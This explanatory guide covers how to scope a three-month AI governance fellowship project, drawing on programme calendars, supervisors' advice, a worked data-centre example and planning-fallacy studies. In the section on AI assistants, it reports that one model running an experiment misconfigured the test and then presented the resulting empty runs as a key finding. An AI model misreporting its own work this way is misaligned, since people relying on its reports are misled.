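# Choosing an AI governance fellowship project that can be finished in three months

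## Fellowship terms and the work they ask for

An AI governance fellowship is a funded, fixed-term programme in which a person does a supervised project on how governments, companies and other bodies should steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Three organisations run established fellowships: the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank with offices in London and Washington; the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank whose staff work mostly remotely; and ERA, a talent organisation in Cambridge, England. Their fellowships currently last ten or twelve weeks.

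Fellows are usually new to AI governance, though many have work experience. GovAI's job posting *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* describes cohorts that range from recent graduates to senior government officials and include lawyers, journalists and software engineers. ERA has taken undergraduates with strong project work, and IAPS requires neither technical expertise nor policy experience. So a typical fellow has to learn a subject and produce something in it during the same few weeks.

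Each fellow has a supervisor, a subject expert who guides the project (IAPS and ERA say "mentor"). A research manager, employed by the programme, helps the fellow plan the work and stay on schedule. A project's output is what it produces, such as a paper, a dataset, an event or a policy memo (a few pages recommending an action to a named decision-maker). Scoping means deciding which question the project will answer, by what method, for whom and in what form.

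The usual advice on scoping is to pick a question that is narrow and decision-relevant. A question is narrow if the fellow can say in advance what the possible answers are and what evidence would decide between them. It is decision-relevant if the answer could change what an identifiable person or body does. "How should governments regulate advanced AI?" is neither. "Do these two laws require AI developers to report the same incidents?" is narrow because the fellow can answer it by comparing two texts, and decision-relevant if an official is about to write guidance on one of them.

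### Three calendars

| Programme | Latest term announced | Weeks | How the weeks divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI (London and Washington) | 7 June to 27 August 2027 | 12 | Two exploring topics, ten carrying out the project |
| IAPS | 22 February to 14 May 2027 | 12 | Two in Washington, ten on the project |
| ERA | 18 January to 26 March 2027 | 10 | Ten on the project, with work on the topic starting after acceptance |

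GovAI closed applications for its summer 2027 terms on 22 November 2026. Its call for the previous term, *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, gives the fullest description of the schedule. Fellows spend two weeks exploring the field and then settle on a research proposal with input from their supervisors. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* describes the same pattern for the Washington fellowship, which focuses on US policy. *Summer Fellowship 2025* allowed "the first week or two" for this stage.

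The IAPS fellowship begins with two compulsory weeks in Washington. According to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, fellows spend them meeting their supervisors, training on AI systems and policy problems, workshopping their projects, and attending roundtables and briefings. They then have ten weeks with their supervisors, in Washington, in London or from home. The 2024 term was longer, running fourteen weeks from 8 July to 11 October.

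ERA, by contrast, has lengthened its fellowship. The summer 2025 term lasted eight weeks, as did the winter 2026 term, according to *Fellowship (Winter 2026)*, a listing on the Effective Altruism website. The summer 2026 term is ten weeks long, from 6 July to 11 September, according to a university notice, C2D3's *ERA*. The two extra weeks give fellows a quarter more time, which is a lot when they still have to find the relevant documents and people.

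A ten-week fellowship has fifty working days, and other activities take up some of them. ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists more than thirty speakers and more than fifteen workshops in its eight-week 2025 fellowship, which is five or six events a week for a fellow who attended everything. GovAI's fellows have weekly seminars, question-and-answer sessions with experts, skills workshops and meetings where they comment on each other's drafts. GovAI also expects its research managers to help fellows with their job search as well as their projects. IAPS and ERA both ask for a presentation at the end. A fellow who wants a supervisor's comments on a complete draft, and a week or two to act on them, may have about seven weeks for research and writing.

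The end date is also firm for many fellows. GovAI sponsors three-month visas for its London fellows. ERA tells applicants that they will need to take leave from their jobs or arrange a break from their studies. IAPS and ERA grant some extensions, but fellows cannot count on one when they choose their question, because IAPS takes applications for extensions during the fellowship and ERA offers them only in select cases.

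### What the programmes accept

GovAI lets fellows choose the form of their output, which may be a report, white paper, journal article, op-ed or blog post, provided it addresses an audience relevant to AI governance. These formats take very different amounts of work. A fellow can draft and place an op-ed within the term, but peer review of a journal article will often continue after the term ends. The choice of format therefore affects the size of the project, and GovAI's staff offer help with both decisions together.

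ERA requires a written output and a talk at its closing research symposium. It accepts more varied outputs than GovAI, including policy briefs, working papers, technical reports, replications and audits, documented code, and a strategy document for founding an organisation. ERA promises to help fellows scope something "ambitious but achievable" and says the bar is "rigour, decision-usefulness, and clarity". Decision-usefulness bears most directly on the choice of question, because it is hard to meet that standard without some idea of who would use the answer. Publication is optional, and fellows who want to publish can ask their mentor about timing, scope and where to submit.

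IAPS divides its fellowship into a research track and an applied track. On the research track, a fellow scopes a question with the supervisor in the first weeks, then takes "primary ownership" of the analysis and writing and aims for a publishable output. In its 2025 call, preserved in NGOBOX's *Applications Invited for IAPS AI Policy Fellowship 2025*, IAPS expected fellows in general to complete "advanced drafts of policy writing", lead presentations or events, or produce smaller outputs in response to short-term policy opportunities. The research track now sets a somewhat higher bar, because a publishable piece must be more finished than an advanced draft, even if it isn't published by the last day.

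The programmes' selection criteria also indicate the work they expect. One of the four strengths GovAI lists is judgment, which includes the ability to prioritise between research directions and "good intuitions about the feasibility of different research directions". This is the clearest sign in its calls that the size of a project matters. GovAI does not limit the size of the question, but it tries to admit people who will notice when a question is too big, or who show signs of learning to. The previous call, GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, uses the same wording apart from spelling.

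IAPS looks first for good judgement and an aptitude for understanding the implications of AI, and treats research and writing skill as a strong plus. In its 2024 call, it asked more specifically for people who understood the importance of actionable recommendations and could tie them to specific stakeholders, which is close to asking for decision-relevance. ERA says it values "reasoning transparency and epistemic humility above all else". Such humility might help a fellow admit in week three that a question is too large, though ERA does not make that connection.

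### Who chooses the question

GovAI and ERA let fellows choose their own topic, with advice. IAPS usually places fellows on work their supervisor has already started.

GovAI fellows choose their project in the first two weeks, and they have suggestions to draw on. Another job posting, GovAI's *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, lists collecting project suggestions from GovAI's staff and network before the fellows arrive as one of the duties. The research managers then meet each fellow weekly and have "primary ownership" of ensuring that fellows set clear goals and timelines, while the supervisors are mainly responsible for feedback on the work itself.

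ERA starts earlier, developing project ideas with the new cohort and matching fellows with mentors once it has made its final offers, according to its *About the Fellowship*. Each fellow has an hour-long call with their mentor every week. In *Join the Team*, a 2025 staff recruitment pack, ERA assigns research managers up to fifteen projects each and asks them to guide fellows in "finding & scoping their projects". If the early conversations go well, a fellow can arrive with a question half settled and gain roughly the two weeks that GovAI spends on exploration.

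A free choice of project is risky because fellows make it when they know least. A newcomer cannot easily tell which parts of a problem other people have already solved, which documents are confidential, or which officials will answer an email. Lists of suggested topics help only a little. ERA's *Understanding AI Risks*, written when the term was eight weeks, suggests governance topics such as liability and insurance systems that allocate responsibility for AI harms, and institutional designs that let regulators adapt quickly to new capabilities. ERA offered these as guidance, and each is a whole research field, so a fellow who chose one would still have nearly all the scoping to do. Slow scoping also leaves less time for the project itself. If two weeks of exploration at GovAI become four, the fellow loses a fifth of the time for carrying out the project.

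The risk also varies with the person. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) records that some fellows took up subjects entirely new to them while others extended their previous work. Those extending previous work have already made many of the mistakes that lead newcomers to oversized questions, so they can probably take on a larger one.

IAPS typically places fellows in their supervisor's workstream, after a matching process that considers each fellow's interests, career goals and skills. In each cohort, it also accepts a limited number of independent proposals from fellows who have an especially strong idea and the skills to pursue it on their own. IAPS was already telling applicants in 2024 that "Fellows will work on the supervisor's agenda", and it expected fellows to assist with research, distil policy ideas for government agencies and co-author reports or op-eds.

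This arrangement should lower the risk that a fellow takes on too large a question. A supervisor who has worked on chip export controls for several years has already divided the subject into parts and knows which part is missing. The fellow gets a reading list, some contacts and quite possibly a reader who is waiting for the result. This effect on scope is an inference from how the arrangement works. The reason IAPS gives is that embedding lets fellows experience policy work more fully and contribute to projects with real impact.

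Joining existing work also has drawbacks. The fellow gives up some freedom and may end up with a share in a large report whose completion depends on other people. IAPS lists a former fellow, Severin Field, as a contributor to a forthcoming report on democratic oversight of AI; Field also published a blog post on AI researchers' views of self-improving AI. A question drawn from a supervisor's agenda may still be too large, since experts can misjudge how long a task will take a beginner. Fellows on the IAPS research track still have to scope a question within the workstream, and they can misjudge its size too.

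### Applied tracks

Some fellows do no research project. On GovAI's applied track, they work in areas such as communications, events, operations or programme management. In GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, fellows were to choose their own projects, with two weeks to explore and ten to execute. But for 2027, GovAI or a partner organisation pitches the projects, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*. Partners have included the UK's AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Past projects include an event series, an outreach and brand strategy for an AI safety organisation, and a training programme for policymakers. GovAI now directs applicants who want to do policy research, or to communicate research to policymakers, to the research track.

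The IAPS applied track is for hands-on policy work, and IAPS warns that it calls for adapting to events more than specialising deeply in one question. Former fellows have run policy workshops, helped evaluate grant applications and collaborated on policy memos. ERA has no separate applied track, although it now advertises its fellowship as a "research and entrepreneurship programme".

An applied project can still be too big, but it tends to have an outside check. A workshop has a date and a guest list. A partner that pitches a project wants a particular thing done and will presumably notice if the work is not progressing. GovAI applies its feasibility criterion to this track too, but refers to "projects" instead of "research directions".

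### How far to trust the programme documents

Calls for applications are good evidence of dates, formats and formal arrangements, but weaker evidence of how large a question a fellow should take on, because they are also written to recruit. ERA offers fellows the chance to work full-time "on questions you believe are important", and IAPS mentions projects that could influence national and global AI policy. A fellow who relied on those phrases to scope a project would probably choose too large a subject.

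The job postings are more informative because they describe the staff's daily work. IAPS's *(Senior) Programs Associate* includes regular check-ins with fellows and monitoring of their research progress, while the GovAI and ERA postings include goals, timelines and project planning. All three organisations evidently expect fellows to need help finishing on time. Even so, GovAI tells prospective research managers that they will help fellows deliver "ambitious projects".

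Explicit advice to choose a narrow question comes mostly from supervisors and former fellows. None of the 2027 calls includes it. The closest wording is "feasibility" in GovAI's call and "achievable" in ERA's, where it comes after "ambitious".

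## How supervisors advise fellows to narrow a question

Two experienced researchers have written detailed advice on narrowing a question. One was supervising ERA fellows in July 2024 and wrote a week into the term, after discussing projects with about six of them. The other wrote in the early 2020s, near the end of a doctorate in AI governance and after about two and a half years at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where GovAI began. The Oxford researcher's advice was for early-career researchers in general. Neither researcher set out a full procedure, but their suggestions can be combined into one.

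### From ten ideas to one question

The Oxford researcher advises newcomers to start by writing out at least ten project ideas and asking someone more senior to rank the best few. Each idea should include a topic, a framing of the problem and a rough sense of the results it might produce, so "compute governance" (policy on the chips and data centres that AI needs) would not count. The researcher estimates that 80 to 100 per cent of a beginner's ideas are bad, and the beginner can't tell which, so the list has to be long. People tend to be polite about a single idea, but ranking ten forces them to state a preference.

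Next, the fellow names an audience. The ERA supervisor suggests listing the specific people the work should affect, such as officials at a particular agency, and preferring projects that the fellow has some way to share with them. Otherwise a fellow can spend months on a paper of 20 to 50 pages and then find that nobody would act on it. The best check is to talk to a few of the intended readers early. The Oxford researcher adds a check that a fellow can do alone, which is to imagine that the project reaches a strong and surprising conclusion and ask whether a regulator or an AI company should then do anything differently. If not, the fellow can drop the idea before starting.

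The ERA supervisor proposed that, in an eight-week term, a fellow who still has several candidate topics could spend about two weeks on shallow reviews (quick surveys of each topic) and the remaining six on the best one. The reviews help the fellow find out early if a topic has no usable data or if other people have already covered it.

The ERA supervisor also writes a one- or two-page outline at the start of a project and sends it to about ten people, telling them what kind of comment would help, such as whether the direction is worthwhile or whether one argument holds up. A reader may know something that would change the whole project, and it is much better to learn this in week two than in week ten.

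The outline needs some preparatory work. In a reply to Anaeli V. in *So You Want to Contribute to AI Governance Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, who reads job applications from AI governance researchers, says the project ideas junior people send him are usually too broad or vague to judge. They have usually spent less than half an hour on them. Scher suggests first spending a couple of hours surveying the literature, writing a detailed plan and testing some of the riskier parts, though he wonders whether that is asking too much.

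Even careful consultation can miss a competing project. Anaeli V., who has a background in policy and international relations, chose a question about AI and biosecurity governance from a published list, defined its scope and mapped the relevant regulation, talking to experts throughout. Anaeli V. then learned that someone at another organisation was already working on a nearly identical topic. That work wasn't public, and none of the experts had known about it. Anaeli V. was working independently. A fellow's supervisor or research manager might have heard of the other project, but the experts were well connected too.

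Scher thought overlap between projects matters less than people fear, because two teams working on the same question often bring different ideas to it. Anaeli V. replied that preparatory work alone was not enough to make a distinct contribution. The disagreement is partly about timing. A fellow who discovers a rival project in week nine has already collected interviews or data that can add something, while a fellow in week three has only a plan and should probably change the question.

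The Oxford researcher explicitly advises beginners to "go narrow", because they tend to take on too much and have some chance of giving a small problem an expert treatment. The ERA supervisor also encourages a narrower focus, by asking what the finished product will look like. Fellows arrive wanting to find "gaps in the evals space" (evals are tests of what AI models can do), and they can think about this for months without producing anything concrete. A fellow with several products in mind should rank them and leave the second until the first is finished or on track.

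The ERA supervisor lists policy memos, tools for officials, draft legislative text and short explainers as alternatives to the twenty-page paper that many fellows assume they have to write. The Oxford researcher prefers something public, such as an article, blog post or report, because other people can share and cite it and because publishing forces the author to make it good. The two supervisors would probably disagree about a memo sent privately to one official. The memo seems the better choice for a fellow who has named that official as the audience and has a plan for delivering it.

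The Oxford researcher recommends laborious empirical work. Newcomers are unlikely to produce brilliant theory, but they have more time than senior people and more patience for tedious tasks. The researcher conducted about forty interviews with AI researchers during the doctorate and came to be seen as an expert on certain topics as a result. For another project, one day of work was enough to test the idea. The researcher spent it collecting and sorting reactions on Twitter to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019. Colleagues were unexpectedly excited, so the researcher spent months expanding the project, adding some statistical analysis and later a full case study.

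### A worked example: data centres in the Gulf

Suppose a fellow begins with "Will AI data centres move to the Gulf?" The subject is important and many officials care about it, but the fellow could not say what evidence would settle the question, because the Gulf has several states, "move" could mean building new centres or relocating existing ones, and companies choose sites for many reasons.

GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, published in December 2025, deals with a much smaller question, whether a 100-megawatt data centre costs less to build and run in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States. A fellow could narrow the broad question to this one in four steps, though GovAI's author may have narrowed it differently.

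1. Choose one country. American cloud companies are increasingly exploring sites in the UAE, so it is a natural choice.
2. Choose a comparison. A cost estimate for the UAE is hard to interpret until there is an American one beside it.
3. Choose one reason for building there. Companies might want lower costs, subsidies, new customers or a way round delays at home. Cost is the easiest of these to estimate from prices.
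4. Choose a unit. If both estimates are for the same hypothetical 100-megawatt facility, a difference between them can't come from comparing a large site with a small one.

The question now has only three possible answers: the UAE is cheaper, the US is cheaper, or they cost about the same. Comparing the prices of energy, construction and other inputs will show which is right. The answer also bears on whether US officials should try to speed up permits. They could expect little from faster permits if the UAE were much cheaper, but permits would look more important if costs were similar. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the study with its work for US policymakers, which includes research on how best to build AI infrastructure in the US.

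GovAI found that total costs were similar in the US and the UAE. The US has cheaper energy, a more hospitable natural environment and a strong domestic data-centre industry, but its main disadvantages are higher building costs and permitting delays. The estimates are provisional because public data were sparse and nobody had built a data centre of 100 megawatts or more in the UAE. The model also leaves out differences in how long it takes to connect very large sites to the grid, partly because of the lack of data. This omission is serious if companies are going abroad mainly to save time.

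The study makes an intrinsic cost advantage a less likely explanation for data centres moving to the Gulf. It doesn't rule out other explanations, such as subsidies, expected future savings and a wish to hedge against American delays, so it doesn't settle whether data centres will move there. Narrowing a question typically leaves the larger question unanswered but gives the fellow a usable answer to part of it.

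The example's author, Amelia Michael, was a GovAI Research Scholar, a visiting post that lasts a year, so the study isn't a guide to what fits into a fellowship. A fellow with twelve weeks would need to narrow the question further, perhaps to the cost of electricity alone. Connection times would make a tempting project because the study omitted them, but the fellow would face the same lack of data. Two weeks should be enough to find out whether utilities publish the figures, and the fellow could fall back on electricity prices if they don't.

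### Fitting the work into twelve weeks

A narrow question can still take too long to answer, so the fellow also needs a time budget. The one below is illustrative.

| Stage | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Exploring topics and choosing the question | 2 |
| Research and writing, up to a complete draft | 7 |
| Getting comments and revising | 2 |
| Final corrections and presentation | 1 |

Seven weeks contain 35 working days. If seminars, meetings and networking take up one day a week, 28 remain.

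Suppose a fellow wants to interview twenty officials. Each interview might take an hour, plus an hour of preparation, two hours to write up notes and three for analysis. That is seven hours, or about one working day, so twenty interviews use 20 of the 28 working days available. The fellow has eight days left to write the questions, find people willing to talk and draft the whole report. Recruitment alone could delay the project. If one person in three agrees, the fellow has to contact sixty, and some of those who agree will be free only in week ten.

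Twenty interviews therefore fit only if the fellow starts inviting people during the exploration weeks and writes something short. Ten interviews would leave 18 days for everything else, which is reasonable for a memo or a brief report. The Oxford researcher did forty interviews, but as part of a doctorate.

Even this budget is probably optimistic. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 final-semester psychology students at the University of Waterloo when they would submit their nearly complete honours theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 29.7 per cent finished by the date they had given as their best estimate.

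The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. These predictions averaged 48.6 days, a week less than the actual average, and fewer than half of the students finished by their own worst-case date. These averages understate the delay because they exclude four students who had still not submitted two semesters later.

The theses took 64 per cent longer than the students predicted. If a fellow underestimated by the same proportion, seven weeks of planned work would take eleven and a half. To finish in seven, the fellow would have to choose a project that seemed to need little more than four weeks. This is a rough guide, since it comes from a few dozen undergraduates in one department, but the tendency to underestimate is common. *Backward planning*, a later paper on predicting completion times, cites studies that found it in personal, academic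 and work-related tasks.

In another of their experiments, Buehler and colleagues told students to connect their predictions to relevant past experience, and the optimistic bias disappeared. A fellow could do this by starting from how long their last three substantial pieces of writing took. It would also help to ask a research manager how long similar projects have taken. Observers in the study made more use of past experience than the people doing the task, but they overestimated how long others would need. So the right figure for a fellowship project may well lie between the fellow's estimate and the research manager's.

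### What AI assistants change

AI assistants can shorten parts of this work. In a randomised trial on legal tasks, GovAI researchers and their co-authors found productivity gains of 34 to 140 per cent on most of the tasks. Models have improved since. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight. Legal work is the closer comparison for most fellows, since optimising a script is a coding task with a single measurable goal.

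The models are weaker at deciding what to study and judging the results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tests them on tasks from its own work. In the November 2026 round, which Hong describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an earlier round, in October, in which six models attempted eleven tasks, including research design and short research reports. Each model had one attempt, no human help and roughly the context a new employee would get. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 per cent of the grading criteria on average. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. They could suggest promising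 research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

The models worked alone, so these results don't show how well a fellow would do with an assistant. They do suggest that the fellow should still choose the question and check the findings. They also strengthen the case for a narrow question, because it breaks down into the well-defined tasks that models do best. An assistant could build much of the cost comparison for a data centre once someone has fixed the countries, the size and the list of costs. If it were asked whether data centres will move to the Gulf, it would more likely produce a competent survey of what others have written.

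If an assistant cut note-writing and analysis from five hours per interview to two, twenty interviews would take between eleven and twelve days instead of twenty, and would fit the time available, at least in theory. But the assistant can't make officials reply sooner, and the fellow would need some of the saved time to check its summaries against the recordings.

The advice to do laborious work probably needs updating for the same reason. When the Oxford researcher gave it, few senior people had time to sort a thousand public comments. Now many people could do it in a day or two with an assistant, so a fellow who does it adds less and is more likely to duplicate someone else's project. Laborious work has kept more of its value when it depends on access, such as interviewing people, requesting unpublished records, or persuading a utility to explain its connection queue.

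### The evidence behind the advice

All the advice on choosing a question is opinion based on experience. The ERA supervisor's post came out too early in the term to reflect how that cohort's projects ended. The Oxford researcher draws largely on personal experience, including two projects that went well after colleagues showed early enthusiasm and a third that went well after a lukewarm response. Both attach caveats; the ERA supervisor, for instance, accepts that some people should do a project mainly to learn. The study of thesis students is firmer evidence, but it covers how long work takes, not which questions are worth asking. Nobody seems to have compared fellows who followed this advice with fellows who did not, to see whether it leads to more finished projects or more useful ones.

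## The case for more ambitious questions

A question can be narrow enough to answer in twelve weeks but hardly worth answering. Narrowing also favours questions with available data. In the Gulf example, a fellow who settled for studying electricity prices would refine a known result and ignore the delays that may be sending companies abroad.

Asking who would act on the answer rules out some trivial questions but not all, because officials make trivial decisions too. Chris Olah collects other checks in *Research Taste Exercises*. Rachel Prudden suggests imagining that another group has already published the planned paper, and asking whether it would be exciting to read. Andy Matuschak warns against rushing to carry out an idea as soon as it seems tractable. Fellows are especially prone to this because two weeks into the term they badly want a workable project.

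### Whose judgement to follow

Readers argued at length over the Oxford researcher's advice to let senior people rank a beginner's ideas. One critic objected that young researchers differ too much for a single formula, and that some have great ideas they should pursue whatever their seniors think. The critic also thought the advice was designed to win senior researchers' attention, whereas the best early-career work in AI safety seemed to come from curiosity and reasoning from first principles. But the critic accepted that AI governance, at least as the Oxford group practised it, divides fairly well into smaller problems that a senior person can hand to a junior one.

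The main reply was apparently by Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind with a doctorate from Berkeley. He said that more than 95 per cent of students starting an AI doctorate at Berkeley have bad ideas, even though the programme is very selective. He thought this was because beginners haven't read the existing work, misunderstand the field's goals or lack the intuitions that come from hands-on research, and that cleverness rarely makes up for this. He recommended deferring to experts on the choice of project for about three years and then trusting one's own intuitions. Deferring meant getting continual feedback from a senior person, rather than taking a topic from a five-minute chat.

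Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had told beginners to trust their intuitions. A third participant suspected that Hinton had been lucky, but still worried about teaching a future Hinton to defer. Even if deferring is right for most people, that could be a serious loss, because a few original ideas might be worth more than many competent papers.

The critic answered that three years is long enough for researchers to lose their own taste in problems. They start with a question that has no experts, find a similar one that has supervisors and a literature, and gradually switch to it. The critic gave the example of quantum mechanics, where senior physicists discouraged students for decades from thinking about the foundations, and guessed that this had delayed quantum computing. The replier found the story too neat and would still have bet against any particular beginner's intuition.

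They also disagreed about what would count as evidence, and both were guessing at the results of surveys nobody had run. The replier predicted that most Berkeley graduates would rate their early ideas as much worse than their later ones. The critic pointed out that this wouldn't show the graduates should have deferred more. A better question would be whether they wished they had spent more time on their seniors' problems and less on their own.

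Their estimates were closer than the argument suggests. Even the critic thought that only about 20 per cent of students at one selective summer programme had generally good ideas.

A fellow's more immediate problem is lack of knowledge, because twelve weeks is too short to learn most of what is already known in a field. It is also too short to lose a taste for certain problems, though that danger is greater for someone who goes from one fellowship to the next and takes a supervisor's topic each time. A fellow can guard against this by asking senior people why they rank an idea low. If they reply that somebody has already done it, or that the data are confidential, the fellow should believe them. If they just find it uninteresting, the fellow has a weaker reason to drop it, especially on a new subject where nobody has much expertise.

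### Learning as the main result

In *Advice to junior AI governance researchers*, the ERA supervisor Akash (2024) attaches several caveats to the advice to name an audience and a product. One is that the most important audience is sometimes the fellow. A fellow might spend several months working out whether evals will really help and end up with a much clearer view that nobody else can act on yet, which Akash regards as a legitimate result. Akash also quotes a senior researcher who considers sustained engagement with a topic one of the most important products of research, and who tells people to think about multi-year programmes instead of summer projects.

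The case for a more ambitious question is strong for people who will keep using what they learn. An official who returns to a ministry with a good understanding of evals can use it in every later decision on the subject, whereas a memo on one consultation is out of date once the consultation closes.

Practice in choosing questions may matter too. Shah's *FAQ* (2021), a guide to careers in AI alignment, distinguishes research leads, who set agendas, from research helpers, who carry out the projects leads propose. Leading depends more on taste and helping more on skill, and relatively few helpers become leads. If governance research works the same way, a fellow who hopes to lead it should practice choosing questions, even if the early choices are poor.

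A fellowship can also show someone whether research suits them. *AGI safety career advice* recommends choosing between research, politics, operations and other work mainly by personal fit, meaning what a person is really good at and really enjoys. Months of reading and discussion provide some evidence of fit, but they are a poor test of the rest of the job, such as finishing a draft and revising it after a supervisor criticises it.

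It's also hard to check how much someone has learned. Fellows can feel that they understand a subject until they try to explain it in writing. ERA requires a written output, so its fellows can't treat learning as the only result. An explainer is a good compromise because it can be finished in a few weeks and exposes gaps in the fellow's understanding. Akash's own condition is that learning should be a deliberate choice. A fellow who decides in week two to spend the term on understanding evals is in a much better position than one who meant to write a memo and discovers in week ten that they have nothing to hand in.

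Fellows can learn and make their work useful at the same time. Peter Wildeford, commenting on Akash's post, suggested that researchers could reasonably spend half of a project talking to the people it is for. They would learn about those people's constraints at the beginning, refine their ideas in the middle and try to get the work used at the end. In a twelve-week term, that would leave about 14 days for research and writing, which is enough for a short memo but probably not for a report.

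### Work for a future audience

Another of Akash's caveats is that some research has no audience now but would matter a great deal if governments suddenly became much more worried about AI. In 2024, Akash thought at least one more such shift was quite plausible. Officials might then have only a few weeks or months to decide what to do, which probably isn't long enough to develop a good plan from scratch.

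This is a reason to relax the requirement that someone needs the answer now, but it doesn't favour broad questions. A fellow who asked what governments should do in an AI emergency would probably write something too general to use in one. A narrower question is which existing powers would let a British minister order a company to switch off a model. Perhaps nobody needs the answer today, but the fellow could find it by reading statutes, and the minister's lawyers would want it within hours of a serious incident.

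Anyone can defend an unread paper by saying it will be useful later, so a fellow should at least be able to name the event that would create the demand and the office that would then need the paper. Somebody also has to keep it up to date after the fellow leaves. A permanent organisation might agree to maintain a five-page account of one agency's powers, but it would be much less likely to revise a sixty-page strategy every year.

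### Three ambitious projects

How society can adapt to advanced AI is one of the broadest questions a fellow could choose. According to IAPS, Jamie Bernardi co-authored a paper on it during GovAI's 2024 winter fellowship. The paper came out that May.

Most strategies for managing AI risks try to influence which systems companies develop and how those systems spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that this becomes less feasible as more companies build advanced AI, and that it obstructs beneficial uses along with harmful ones. The paper recommends adaptation as a complement, which it defines as reducing the expected harm from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. The subject is enormous, but this definition keeps the project manageable because it takes the capability and its spread as fixed, so the paper doesn't have to settle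 what companies should build or release.

The paper sorts adaptive measures by whether they avoid harmful uses of AI, defend against them or remedy them, and applies this framework to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers. It also describes a three-step cycle society can use to adapt, and makes recommendations to governments, industry and third parties.

A particular government couldn't use a framework with three examples to decide which measure to fund first or to estimate how well it would work. Bernardi left the more practical work for a second fellowship, at IAPS later in 2024, where the plan was to explore proposals that governments could act on.

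Bernardi was also unusually well placed to attempt it, having co-founded BlueDot Impact, an education charity, and run a course on AI safety. The paper had four other authors, including two from GovAI and one from Oxford's philosophy faculty. It shows that a team including a fellow can finish a broad conceptual paper, but it is weak evidence of what a newcomer could do alone.

The Oxford researcher's paper on structured access is a better example of one person persisting with an idea. Structured access means letting people use an AI system through a controlled interface instead of giving them the system itself. Colleagues were lukewarm when the researcher first described a very undeveloped version of the idea, but the researcher began writing anyway. Colleagues became excited when they saw the first draft, and more so after a talk. The researcher decided to put more work into it only after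 that.

By then the researcher had enough experience to trust their own judgement slightly more, and a first-time fellow doesn't have that experience. Still, the case suggests that a fellow whose idea gets a lukewarm reception could spend a week writing a short draft and show it to the same people, since colleagues can't judge an idea well from a vague description. If they are still unmoved, the fellow has lost a week. This is only one case, though, and people are more likely to write about the times when persistence paid off.

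The Dovetail fellowship, which focused on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are and how they pursue goals), had a less encouraging outcome. In about three months, four fellows produced four explainers, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers. The organiser said the group had no real results to publish yet because it takes about three months just to bring people up to speed in the field. The same thing had happened in an earlier project with different participants. The organiser responded by extending the fellowship by several months.

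The organiser noticed that in comparable programmes that did produce papers, the projects were mostly empirical. Participants could form a hypothesis, train a small model and analyse the results within three months, and they often had a coherent paper even when the results surprised them. A narrow question is practical because any answer to it can be used in the paper. In other cases, an established researcher, such as a professor with a laboratory, could split off a small project from existing work.

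The organiser also accepted some of the blame. Each fellow had a separate project, so they collaborated less and the organiser couldn't follow all the technical work. Writing explainers also took time away from new results. The fellows were working far from full time. At $25 an hour, the roughly $24,000 they had received between them by mid-February comes to about 240 hours each, or six full-time weeks. A governance fellow has more time than that and usually less mathematics to learn, but anyone who chooses a subject that takes months to understand will probably finish the term with an explainer.

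### Combining ambition with a finished piece

A fellow can work on a large question by treating the fellowship as the first part of a longer programme. The fellow writes a page on the large question, divides it into smaller ones and answers one during the term. Bernardi and colleagues' framework could be divided this way. It has three kinds of measure and three kinds of threat, which make nine combinations, and a fellow might study one of them, such as remedies for election manipulation, in a single country. This approach suits doctoral students and people with jobs in the field, who can expect to continue the work. IAPS fellows who join a supervisor's workstream are in a similar position, except that the supervisor owns the programme. Because plans change, the first piece should be useful even if the fellow never writes the second.

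A fellow can also tackle a broad question with senior co-authors, as Bernardi did. The Oxford researcher's most successful paper came from a similar collaboration. In interviews, AI researchers had argued that publishing a model helps people defend against its misuse, much as computer security researchers argue that publishing software flaws encourages companies to fix them. The Oxford researcher doubted the analogy, because misuse of AI might be much harder to fix, and mentioned this at a GovAI meeting. A senior colleague was enthusiastic, co-wrote the paper and helped refine the argument over several drafts.

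Co-authorship works best for fellows who already know the field well enough to contribute to the argument, and whose supervisor wants the paper too. It's less suitable for someone who needs a writing sample, since employers can't easily tell who wrote what. The fellow should ask early how much time the co-authors have during the term. If a supervisor can give only an hour a week, the fellow will get advice but will write the broad paper alone.

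Newcomers with a promising idea but no co-author can start broadly and set an early date for narrowing the project. Until then, they should work on whatever is most likely to make the project fail and try hard to show that it will. In a twelve-week term, the end of week four is a reasonable date. By then they should have a short draft with a definite claim that a supervisor finds worth arguing with. If they don't, they should switch to a smaller question chosen in advance.

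The fallback question has to be very small, because switching after week four leaves five weeks to complete a draft. A fellow who underestimates as badly as the thesis students did would need all five weeks for a project that looks like three weeks' work. A fellow who can't think of a fallback that small should probably narrow the original question from the start.

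## What fellows finished, and when

Some fellows finish within the term. At the Pivotal Research Fellowship, a London programme for AI safety and governance research, a fellow with a legal background completed a paper in nine weeks. It covered liability law for AI companies, particularly in the UK.

Between the offer in December and the start of the term in February, the fellow began narrowing the subject in discussions with a research manager and looked for a mentor. Three or four suitable people were unavailable, and the search ended only near the start of the term.

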